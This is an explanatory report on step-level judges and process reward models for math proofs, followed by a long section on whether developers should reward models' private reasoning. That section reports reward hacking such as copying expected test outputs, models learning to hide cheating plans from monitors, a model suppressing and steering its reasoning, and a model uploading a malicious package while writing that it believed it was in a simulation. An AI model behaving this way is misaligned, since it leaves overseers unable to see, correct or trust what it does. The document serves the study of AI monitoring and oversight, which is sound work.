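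Breaking a proof into smaller claims also makes a judge's decision to accept it easier to check, because a person can review a list of small verdicts more easily than a single score. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof in a more structured form and has a model check it block by block. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system that checks every step on 21 research-level proofs. The system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of the 11 valid ones, while ordinary judges repeatedly accepted some of the invalid proofs. However, 21 proofs are too few to establish an error rate.

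### Formal proof checking as a step label

Lean, a proof assistant, can check each step of a proof written in a formal language without relying on a model's judgment. It accepts a command, called a tactic, only if the tactic is valid at that point in the proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this feedback directly as a step reward for models that write formal proofs.

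Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues extended the idea to proofs in ordinary language. They had Claude models, mostly Sonnet 5, write each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean. The models didn't see Lean's results, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Prose steps before the first Lean failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs.

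Such a label needs no answer key and doesn't depend on later steps, and anyone can check it by running Lean again. It comes closer to the original safety argument than a rollout label does, but it doesn't fully provide endorsement, because Lean will accept a valid step that is pointless or that no person could follow.

Translating the prose into a formal step is also less reliable than the formal check itself, because Lean can reject sound mathematics when the model writes bad code for it. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. After the researchers removed the types of failure that mostly came from bad code, the reviewer still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound in each of the two largest remaining types. A pass from Lean is therefore much stronger evidence than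 a failure, although the reviewer came from the same family of models as the writers and may make the same mistakes.

The labels were still useful. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, where it scored 72.8 against 63.1. The verifier trained on human labels scored higher on ProcessBench, 83.0 to 74.9. The two datasets contain different kinds of mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show which source of labels is better.

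Outside mathematics, someone has to write a formal statement of what counts as correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can write weak or empty specifications that are easy to satisfy. A specification for a sorting program, for example, might require only that the output be as long as the input. A program that returned the list unchanged would pass, much as such a program passed the trivial tests in the MONA experiment.

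### What human audits must sample

Where no formal check exists, people can regularly regrade some of the judge's work. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a rule for doing this when evaluating models. People review a random 20% of the judge's verdicts and accept the whole batch if they disagree with no more than 20% of those they review.

This rule would be unsafe for training. If 90 of 100 reviewed proofs are sound and 10 are flawed, a judge that accepts everything passes the audit without detecting any flawed proofs, because its verdicts differ from the reviewers' on only 10% of the proofs. An audit should therefore report separately how many accepted proofs are flawed and how many rejected proofs are sound.

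To detect drift, auditors need proofs from the current policy, because a judge's accuracy on older text is weak evidence of its accuracy on text optimised to score well with it. They also need proofs that the judge accepted unanimously, since a mistake shared by the verifier and the generator would appear among those. DeepSeek's procedure would send only disputed proofs to experts. The auditors should grade before they see the judge's verdict, as Rahman and colleagues did, because the judge's confidently worded analysis could influence them.

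To help find reward hacking early, auditors could take extra samples of the highest-scoring proofs and of any new style that has become common. They would still need a random sample to estimate how common reward hacking is. They could also have the judge regrade a fixed set of old proofs after each round. If its scores for those proofs change, the judge has changed. If the scores stay the same but people find more flaws in newly accepted proofs, the policy has probably found a weakness in the judge.

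If 2% of accepted proofs are flawed, auditors must read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing a flawed one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% between two rounds, they must read roughly 1,100 proofs from each round. These figures assume that the auditors make no mistakes, but the experts in *GTBench* often disagreed about graduate-level proofs.

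## StepWiser and TIPS: step judges trained from final answers

DeepSeek's verifier writes critiques of proofs, and its training began with experts' grades. Other judges, such as StepWiser (Meta and two American universities, August 2025) and TIPS (September 2026), write similar critiques but learned to judge from final answers, without anyone grading individual steps. Both find wrong steps well, by one measure better than a reward model trained on human labels. They also make rollout labels and judge labels harder to distinguish, because a judge gives reasons for its label in words but may have learned to give that label by predicting outcomes.

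### A judge trained on rollout labels

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first changed how solutions are split into steps. Many systems start a new step at every blank line, which can make a judge grade an explanation separately from the equation it introduces. Xiong and colleagues had a large Llama model divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or finishing a calculation. They then trained the policy to mark such chunks as it wrote. After this training, a Qwen policy with 7 billion parameters used 6.8 steps per solution instead of 9.9 and solved as many problems as before. Labelling needed fewer rollouts because there were fewer steps, but it still took about 14 days on eight GPUs for this policy.

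The policy served as its own completer and wrote 16 continuations after each chunk. Let *Q* be the share that reach the known answer and *Q*₀ the share before the chunk. Xiong and colleagues compared three rules for giving a chunk a positive label:

- *Absolute:* *Q* is above 0. This is Math-Shepherd's hard label.
- *Ratio:* *Q*/*Q*₀ is above a threshold, which was 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter policy.
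- *Effective reward:* *Q* + 0.8*A* is above 0, where *A* is the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

Suppose a chunk cuts the number of successes from 8 in 16 to 1 in 16. The absolute rule still labels it positive, but the other two rules label it negative because the ratio is 0.125 and the effective reward is about −0.51. All three rules give a positive label to a chunk that cuts successes from 8 to 7. They also give one to the nonsensical step in the face-mask solution, which already contains the right answer.

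The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new one, writes an analysis and ends with a positive or negative verdict. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the rollout label and 0 otherwise. The judge is prompted to look for explicit errors, but the label depends on how often continuations succeeded. If the policy usually recovers from a false statement, a judge that spots the statement and rejects the chunk gets a reward of 0.

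Even so, the training worked well. On ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, the best judge scored 61.9. A classifier trained on the same labels, which gave its verdicts without written analysis, scored 39.7. The Qwen team's reward model trained on human labels had scored 56.5, but it too was a classifier, so the judge's lead over it could come from written analysis as much as from the labels.

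The choice of labeling rule also mattered. The judge scored only 53.8 with absolute labels, possibly because these depend heavily on the problem's difficulty, which a judge can often estimate without reading the chunk. Comparing success rates before and after the chunk removes much of this dependence.

The judge still makes mistakes like those in rollout labels. On OlympiadBench, it located 61.4% of the errors but accepted only 48.8% of the sound solutions, not far above the 41.3% for the Qwen team's model trained on rollout labels. If completers often fail after a sound step, a judge rewarded for predicting those failures will learn to reject such steps. The limited ability of a 7-billion-parameter model may also explain some of these mistakes.

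Xiong and colleagues used the judge in policy training only to select data. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with wrong answers, and the judge picked the remaining solution with the best average chunk score. Fine-tuning on these picks raised the policy's average accuracy on two test sets from 60.1% to 63.0%. Selecting by answers alone gave 60.9%, and selecting with the best classifier gave 61.9%. In a separate test, the judge rejected chunks while the policy was writing and made it try again, up to five times, which raised accuracy from 57.4% to 63.3%.

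These figures measure only final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether selecting the best-reasoned solutions among those with right answers reduces trace error, though it is a natural way to try. They also don't show how reliable the judge would be as a reward, because no policy was trained directly against it.

### Rewarding only the verdict

TIPS uses no rollouts. The judge reads a whole solution, reasons about it, labels every paragraph 1 or 0, and then gives a verdict on whether the final answer is correct. Fan and colleagues reward the judge based only on this verdict, whatever step labels it gives.

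The judge evaluates each solution several times. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and applies the difference to everything the judge wrote in that attempt, including the step labels. Suppose the judge evaluates a solution with a wrong answer four times and rejects the answer in three of them. Those three attempts each earn a reward of 1 and the fourth earns 0, so the average is 0.75. After subtraction, the three each get +0.25 and the fourth gets −0.75. The three get the same credit even if one found the real error, another blamed a sound step, and the third marked every step correct.

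The method therefore depends on attempts that find the real error giving the right verdict more often, across many solutions, than attempts that miss it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a solution concludes that 0 raised to a huge power is 1 because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A judge that notices the solution has swapped the base and the exponent has good reason to reject the answer.

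With only 3,200 training solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2. That is higher than the scores of the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM (78.3) and of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 prompted as judges (about 79 each), but lower than o1-mini's (87.9). A version of the model without the long reasoning improved from 63.8 to 77.7. When Fan and colleagues made this version output its labels without reasoning first, training improved its score by only 0.7 points.

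The reasoning model's ProcessBench score rose by almost 25 points with training, but the share of its best-of-8 picks that were right rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

An earlier system, *RL Tango* (2025), also rewarded its judge mainly for the final verdict, with a smaller reward for following the required format. The judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which Xiong and colleagues took as evidence that a judge needs explicit step labels. The TIPS results weaken that conclusion and suggest that the base model matters a great deal, since *RL Tango*'s judge started from an older and weaker Qwen model.

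*RL Tango* went further than either of the later systems by using the judge's step labels to reward a policy while both models trained. The policy averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for training on answers alone. The weight of the step rewards decayed from 0.1 to 0.001 to limit reward hacking. The rest of the reward came from checking answers, so both parts ultimately depended on the answer key.

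### When verdicts and step labels separate

Fan and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the judge's verdicts and of its step labels during training. In three base models, the two accuracies generally rose together, with correlations between 0.78 and 1.00. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two skills that improve during training will be correlated. A case where the two accuracies diverge is more informative.

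Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and fell at later checkpoints. In a counterpart distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained to imitate that model's reasoning, verdicts and step labels both improved and then levelled off.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the first model learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without working out where. The distilled model already tended to check solutions step by step, so rewarding its verdicts strengthened that habit. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models that may differ in other ways. As a precaution, Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter, which can be checked without step labels.

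TIPS had weaker results on agent tasks than in mathematics. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, the average share of first errors located rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points with TIPS, depending on the base model, though one model got worse on one of the four task sets. When an agent fails because it never looked something up, there may be no clearly wrong step for the judge to find.

### When predicting the answer requires checking the steps

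Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, in terms of information measured in bits. Let *Y* be the true step labels, *D* whether the final answer is right, and *Z* the judge's written reasoning. *R* stands for what the model has taken in from the problem and solution before it starts to write, and *P*ₑ is its rate of wrong verdicts. They prove that:

I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*P*ₑ) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

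The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the steps. The right side is the judge's uncertainty about the answer before it reasons, minus both an allowance for wrong verdicts and the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge were given the correct label for every step.

Suppose right and wrong answers look equally likely at first, which is one bit of uncertainty. If 5% of verdicts are wrong and the steps fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.71 bits of information about the steps. If the judge could guess the verdict with 90% accuracy before reasoning, the minimum falls to about 0.18 bits. When wrong steps often lead to right answers, the last term can reduce the minimum to zero.

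The theorem's minimum can never exceed one bit, because an answer is either right or wrong. A judge can supply that bit without reading the steps, by solving the problem itself and concluding that any solution with a different answer contains an error somewhere. Identifying which of four equally suspicious steps is wrong would take two more bits. The theorem excludes verdicts that the model knows before it reasons, but it doesn't exclude this shortcut, because the judge solves the problem during its reasoning.

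This shortcut was probably available to the TIPS judge. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 80% of the 2026 AIME problems, and the training solutions were for MATH problems, which are mostly easier. Strong models often took the same shortcut in Sun and colleagues' tests.

Fan and colleagues have good evidence against the idea that TIPS merely produces better problem-solvers. When they trained the version without long reasoning to solve problems instead, its ProcessBench score barely changed, from 63.8 to 62.8, so skill at solving doesn't automatically bring skill at locating errors. But the TIPS judge may still rely on its own solution, and comparing that solution with the one it is judging could be an effective way to find where they diverge. When the two final answers match, the judge has no incentive to look further, because the match already settles the verdict and more checking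 brings no extra reward.

To predict whether a final answer is correct, a judge therefore has to check the steps when it can't solve the problem unaided, it can't guess correctness from difficulty or style, and wrong steps in that kind of problem usually lead to wrong answers. As models improve, there will be fewer problems that the judge can't solve unaided.

A judge that compares two responses to a request can choose the right one for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that even strong models gave flawed critiques for 20–30% of their correct preferences. It attributes this to guessing, since a model can guess one of two options but can seldom guess an open-ended mathematical answer. A TIPS judge works on mathematics, but its verdict also has only two possible values.

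Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tracked this drift during training. They rewarded some judges only for choosing the response that people preferred, and others for also giving the reasons that people had given. Both groups chose about equally well on the training data. The share of human reasons that the judges reproduced fell from 25% to 21% when only the choice was rewarded, and rose to 37% when the reasons were rewarded too. Among the judges rewarded only for the choice, one-sided praise of the winning response grew from 18% to 62% of the reasons they gave. Preferences are less clear-cut than mathematics, so a step judge may not decline as sharply, but the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct case shows that it can.

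### Reward, skill and written reasons

These results make it easier to keep apart three things that the word "judge" tends to run together.

Xiong and colleagues rewarded agreement with success rates, and Fan and colleagues rewarded verdicts on answers. Neither group rewarded the judge for giving an explanation that a person would accept.

Only a comparison with step labels from people or a formal checker can show what a judge has learned, because the reward doesn't determine it. DeepMind's 2022 outcome reward model agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The TIPS judges likewise learned much more about wrong steps than their reward required.

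A person can check a judge's written reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read feedback from the less accurate TIPS judge on 60 solutions. The judge had located the first error correctly in 47 of them and explained it correctly in 38 of those 47. In the other nine, almost one in five, it pointed to the right step but gave a wrong or inadequate reason.

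A StepWiser example shows how such a reason can go uncorrected. A problem gives the weights of Cindy's school books and asks for the total. The policy assumes early on that she has two mathematics books and two science books, which the problem doesn't state. A later chunk says correctly that her English book weighs 3 pounds. The judge rightly accepts that chunk, but its analysis lists the invented numbers of books among the facts given in the problem. The training reward would have depended only on the verdict, so it would not have discouraged this mistake.

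### Tracing a label to its source of truth

A developer can find the basis for a judge's label by asking what determined the reward or training label, then what determined that, and so on until the answer is people, an answer key, a formal checker or another model's unaided opinion.

| Judge | What training rewarded or imitated | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|
| StepWiser | agreement with rollout labels | answer key |
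| TIPS | verdict on the final answer | answer key |
| PRM by Rahman and colleagues | repeated checks by a larger model | that model's opinion |
| OpenAI's small PRMs | labels from the large PRM | people who had seen the answers |
| DeepSeek's verifier | experts' scores, then automatic ones | experts, then the verifier and meta-verifier |

A mistake in the answer key would change the rollout labels for StepWiser and the rewarded verdict for TIPS, so both judges would learn something different. It would not affect labels from a model that never saw the key, though that model's earlier training may have involved answer keys.

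In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues exclude feedback derived from observed outcomes, and both judges are trained on such feedback. In use, they can still resemble the judges that MONA permits, because both can score new solutions without an answer key and StepWiser scores each chunk without using what the policy writes after it. But a policy rewarded by StepWiser would be learning to write steps that a model predicts will succeed.

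The place to look for weaknesses in a judge trained from an answer key is solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, because checking the final answer won't reveal the error. An overall ProcessBench score isn't enough, because only 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues included end in the right answer.

Fan and colleagues don't report a separate score for those 521. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, their best judge scored 80.0. A hypothetical judge could reach that score by passing every sound solution, locating every error in solutions with wrong answers, and locating only about 6 of the 259 errors in solutions with right answers. On the other three sets, it could match the TIPS score without locating any errors in solutions with right answers. Their judge makes mistakes on the remaining solutions, so it must have located more of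 these errors than the hypothetical one, but the published scores don't show how many.

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to university-level science and engineering problems, and experts found that 17% reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The benchmark contains 2,530 solutions chosen because a model had judged them inconsistently. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to check final answers, judged the answer correctly 88.7% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 73.3% when it also had to judge whether the derivation was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 91.5% to 88.6%.

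## Developers' case against rewarding visible reasoning

Some AI developers now argue that nobody should reward a model's private reasoning for how it reads, even if better judges would catch more flawed derivations. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat can teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. That July, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that reasoning text gives overseers a rare view of what a model is doing, and that developers could lose this view by training the text to look acceptable.

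In 2023 OpenAI expected process supervision to make reasoning more interpretable, but some of the same people later saw a danger in it. Baker co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and two of his co-authors, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the July position paper.

### Reasoning as evidence

The solutions in PRM800K combined reasoning and answer in one text. Newer *reasoning models* write two texts: *private reasoning*, usually called the chain of thought, and then a *presented solution* for the user. If training rewards only the result, it does not directly reward the model for private reasoning that looks good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares this to a person's freedom to think without punishment for "thought crimes".

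A *monitor* is an automated system that reads this reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a monitor to find such signs. The first is necessity, since models have to write out some of their reasoning. A Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes. A chain of dependent steps too long for those layers has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. The second is propensity, since models often write out their thinking even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

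A penalty could spoil this evidence. Suppose a coding model passes its tests 60% of the time when it works honestly and every time it cheats, and only its private reasoning reveals the cheating. The developer considers subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
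| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without a penalty for writing out a plan to cheat, the model learns to cheat but gains nothing by hiding the plan, so people can read it and fix the tests. The penalty makes open cheating score worse than honest work, as the developer intended, but cheating without writing out the plan now earns the most reward. If the cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it in writing, the model can't hide the plan this way and the penalty works. The penalty becomes more dangerous as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

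Endorsement creates the same incentive, because the policy gains by leaving out whatever an informed person would reject.

Korbak and colleagues do not rule out supervising private reasoning. They think process supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks that are hard to evaluate, and that a dramatic gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. They also warn against unconditional promises to preserve monitorability.

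### Stated policies and disclosed lapses

OpenAI has the most explicit policy. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's reasoning from users, mainly to protect that reasoning from supervision pressure in the long term. Korbak and colleagues explain that such pressure could arise because a company whose users can read the reasoning has legal and reputational reasons to make it look safe.

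In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

Both companies have since disclosed that they broke these rules by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes several cases in which Anthropic exposed private reasoning to the systems that produced the reward. For Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid this at all. Later cases came from technical errors. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a tool to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also read the reasoning.

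| Developer and model | Share of training episodes exposed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | at most 1.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% |

The error behind the 8% figure also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The last row comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which a Webull news item summarises. Anthropic has introduced controls meant to bring the share below 0.1%. In an earlier risk update, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that, given the errors in its training and other processes, its work was not rigorous enough for more capable models.

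Redwood thinks a simple audit of 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. If each input had an 8% chance of containing private reasoning, such an audit would miss the error only about once in 4,000 tries. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. Any developer who claims not to reward reasoning text could run that test.

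It is hard to tell whether the lapses did any damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that its own lapse had little effect. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant. The reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models, but still sees a roughly 3% chance that the training taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

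The remaining doubt is whether a model could learn to stop mentioning such goals if it rarely mentioned them to begin with. Suppose it mentioned them in 0.1% of the exposed episodes and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. With 1.5% of episodes exposed, that would be about 15 episodes in every million. The grader's average behaviour would look unchanged, and the monitorability score might too. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought this kind of learning was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

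Eleven Google DeepMind researchers signed the position paper, including Shah and Lindner, who had worked on MONA. But as of late 2025, neither Google DeepMind nor Elon Musk's xAI had said publicly whether it trained against its models' reasoning.

Safety claims now rely more on evidence from reasoning text. Redwood's post on the first lapses noted that Anthropic didn't rely much on this evidence. By August 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic was arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they are bad at keeping things out of their reasoning.

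### The objection applied to each label

If a developer uses judge labels to reward private reasoning, the policy learns to write whatever looks acceptable to the judge. Policies have already learned wording that raises a judge's scores without improving the mathematics. But the monitorability objection would apply even to a judge that could not be fooled, because correctly rejecting every step that contains a bad plan creates an incentive for the policy to stop writing such plans down.

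Human labels have the same problem. A labeller also sees only the text, so a policy earns more reward by omitting anything the labeller would mark Bad. The main reason to think human labels safer than automatic ones was that they reward steps a person endorses, but this also makes them risky to use on private reasoning.

Rollout labels are assigned without any person or model judging the text of a step. Suppose a step says that the program should copy the expected outputs from the test file. If continuations from that step pass the tests, the step gets a high label, and removing the statement about copying would not raise it. Training on these labels therefore rewards cheating without rewarding the policy for hiding it.

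Rollout labels do not reward writing that people can follow. They score a step by whether a completer model can reach the correct answer from it, so the text only has to help the completer. In Math-Shepherd the completer is a different model, which means the policy must at least write steps that another model can use. A policy that completes its own solutions could earn equally good labels with shorthand that only it can use.

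Rollout labels also keep their advantage only if they are used directly. The labels don't depend on how a step is worded, but if a PRM or judge trained on them supplies the reward, the policy can again increase its reward by changing the wording.

### Supervising only the presented solution

One reply is to grade only what the model presents, not its private reasoning. Developers could reward DeepSeek's generator, for example, for a rigorous proof and an honest self-assessment, even if the reasoning behind them was untidy. MONA's overseer can likewise rate a proposed action without rating the reasoning that led to it. This keeps outcome independence, and a monitor can still check the private reasoning for signs of trouble.

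The developers' argument implies that human approval covers only the steps a model presents. That is enough for a proof, because a valid argument is valid however the model found it. But a model that recommends closing a factory could reach its conclusion for one reason and present another. A person who approved every presented step would then have approved a justification written afterwards.

Reasoning and output are also hard to keep apart in training. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both, so training the output to look good can change the reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that this spillover from output training matters more than the accidental exposures. He writes that Claude doesn't sharply distinguish its thinking from its output and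 sometimes thinks in the output. Redwood adds in its review that developers train some models on text from earlier ones, which could pass on bad habits. It therefore considers too much focus on preventing direct training on reasoning a mistake.

Agents make the boundary even harder to maintain. Pachocki writes that models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so they cannot treat everything before the final answer as private.

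### Correct steps and bad intentions

Most step labels concern mathematics. Penalising a mathematical error, such as the statement that there are two days in a day, would not obviously train a model to hide its motives. The experiments behind the monitorability argument penalised signs of an intention to cheat, so they don't show that rewarding correct arithmetic would also make reasoning harder to monitor.

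OpenAI's follow-up experiments give this reply some support. According to Redwood's review, OpenAI applied various amounts of training pressure to reasoning text, nearly always on more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model. Redwood reports that the properties OpenAI measured, including how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. It finds this convincing for those properties but thinks others, such as rare admissions of misaligned motives, might change at a different rate.

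Korbak and colleagues include training for valid steps among the kinds of process supervision that might make reasoning less faithful. A policy that loses reward for every wrong step may stop writing down guesses and failed attempts. If it remembered the answer from pretraining, it could write a clean derivation and leave that out. Every step would be true, but an overseer would have worse evidence about whether the model could solve new problems.

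Outside mathematics, judging whether a step is sound often means judging its intention. A step that says "I'll change the test so that my program passes" describes bad engineering, but it is also useful evidence of the model's intention. Anthropic's 2023 version of process-oriented learning relied on people or their proxies to discourage deceptive steps. If they do this by giving lower scores to steps that state such intentions, they create the incentive in the right-hand column of the first table.

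### Reasoning that nobody rewards

Leaving private reasoning alone also has a weakness, because a model with no incentive to hide its reasoning may still have no incentive to reveal it. *Do models say what they learn?*, a small study, used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model simple biases, such as approving every loan application from a Canadian. The model came to base its decisions entirely on attributes such as nationality but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning.

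The evidence from larger models was at first more encouraging. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two of its frontier training runs, though it warned that much larger runs might. In March 2026 it still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

By September, however, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was reporting a substantial fall in monitorability, although the company was "fairly confident" that no significant pressure had come from grading the reasoning directly. Most of the fall came from shorter and sometimes empty reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, its monitorability mostly recovered. In some tests, monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's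 final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told models, for example, to avoid certain words while solving a problem. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, or pieces of text, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed this in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told not to think about a history question, Astra described a ceramic mug by a sunlit window and then answered correctly. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

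It also rose along with the model's ability to solve problems without any written reasoning, which weakens the argument from necessity. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so Astra should still leave evidence of its reasoning on tasks it can't do without writing.

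Anthropic's models have had related problems. In June 2026 Anthropic described the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Mythos 5 later uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, even though it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and acted consistently with knowing this. Anthropic had accidentally exposed some of Mythos 5's reasoning to the reward, so neither case shows what happens when developers keep reasoning entirely out of the reward.

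Pachocki suspects that a model can learn to distort its reasoning even if no one grades it. The model may start with well-meaning thoughts, but training on very hard objectives can teach it to change them until they justify whatever achieves the goal. Each step might look acceptable to a reader because the model's own reasoning has already led it to treat the approach as justified.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models directly to keep their reasoning monitorable. It distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may omit the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, people and other models may be unable to understand it, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. The paper treats missing information as the most urgent problem, because no monitor can recover what the text doesn't contain. The proposed training objective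 improved monitorability both in models that had lost some of it and in models that had not.

Rewarding reasoning for being informative is different from rewarding it for being acceptable. A trace in which the model openly plans to cheat shows an overseer what the model will do, so it should score high for informativeness and low for acceptability. OpenAI says it is also looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well its gains would hold up under further training or against a model actively trying to evade the monitor.
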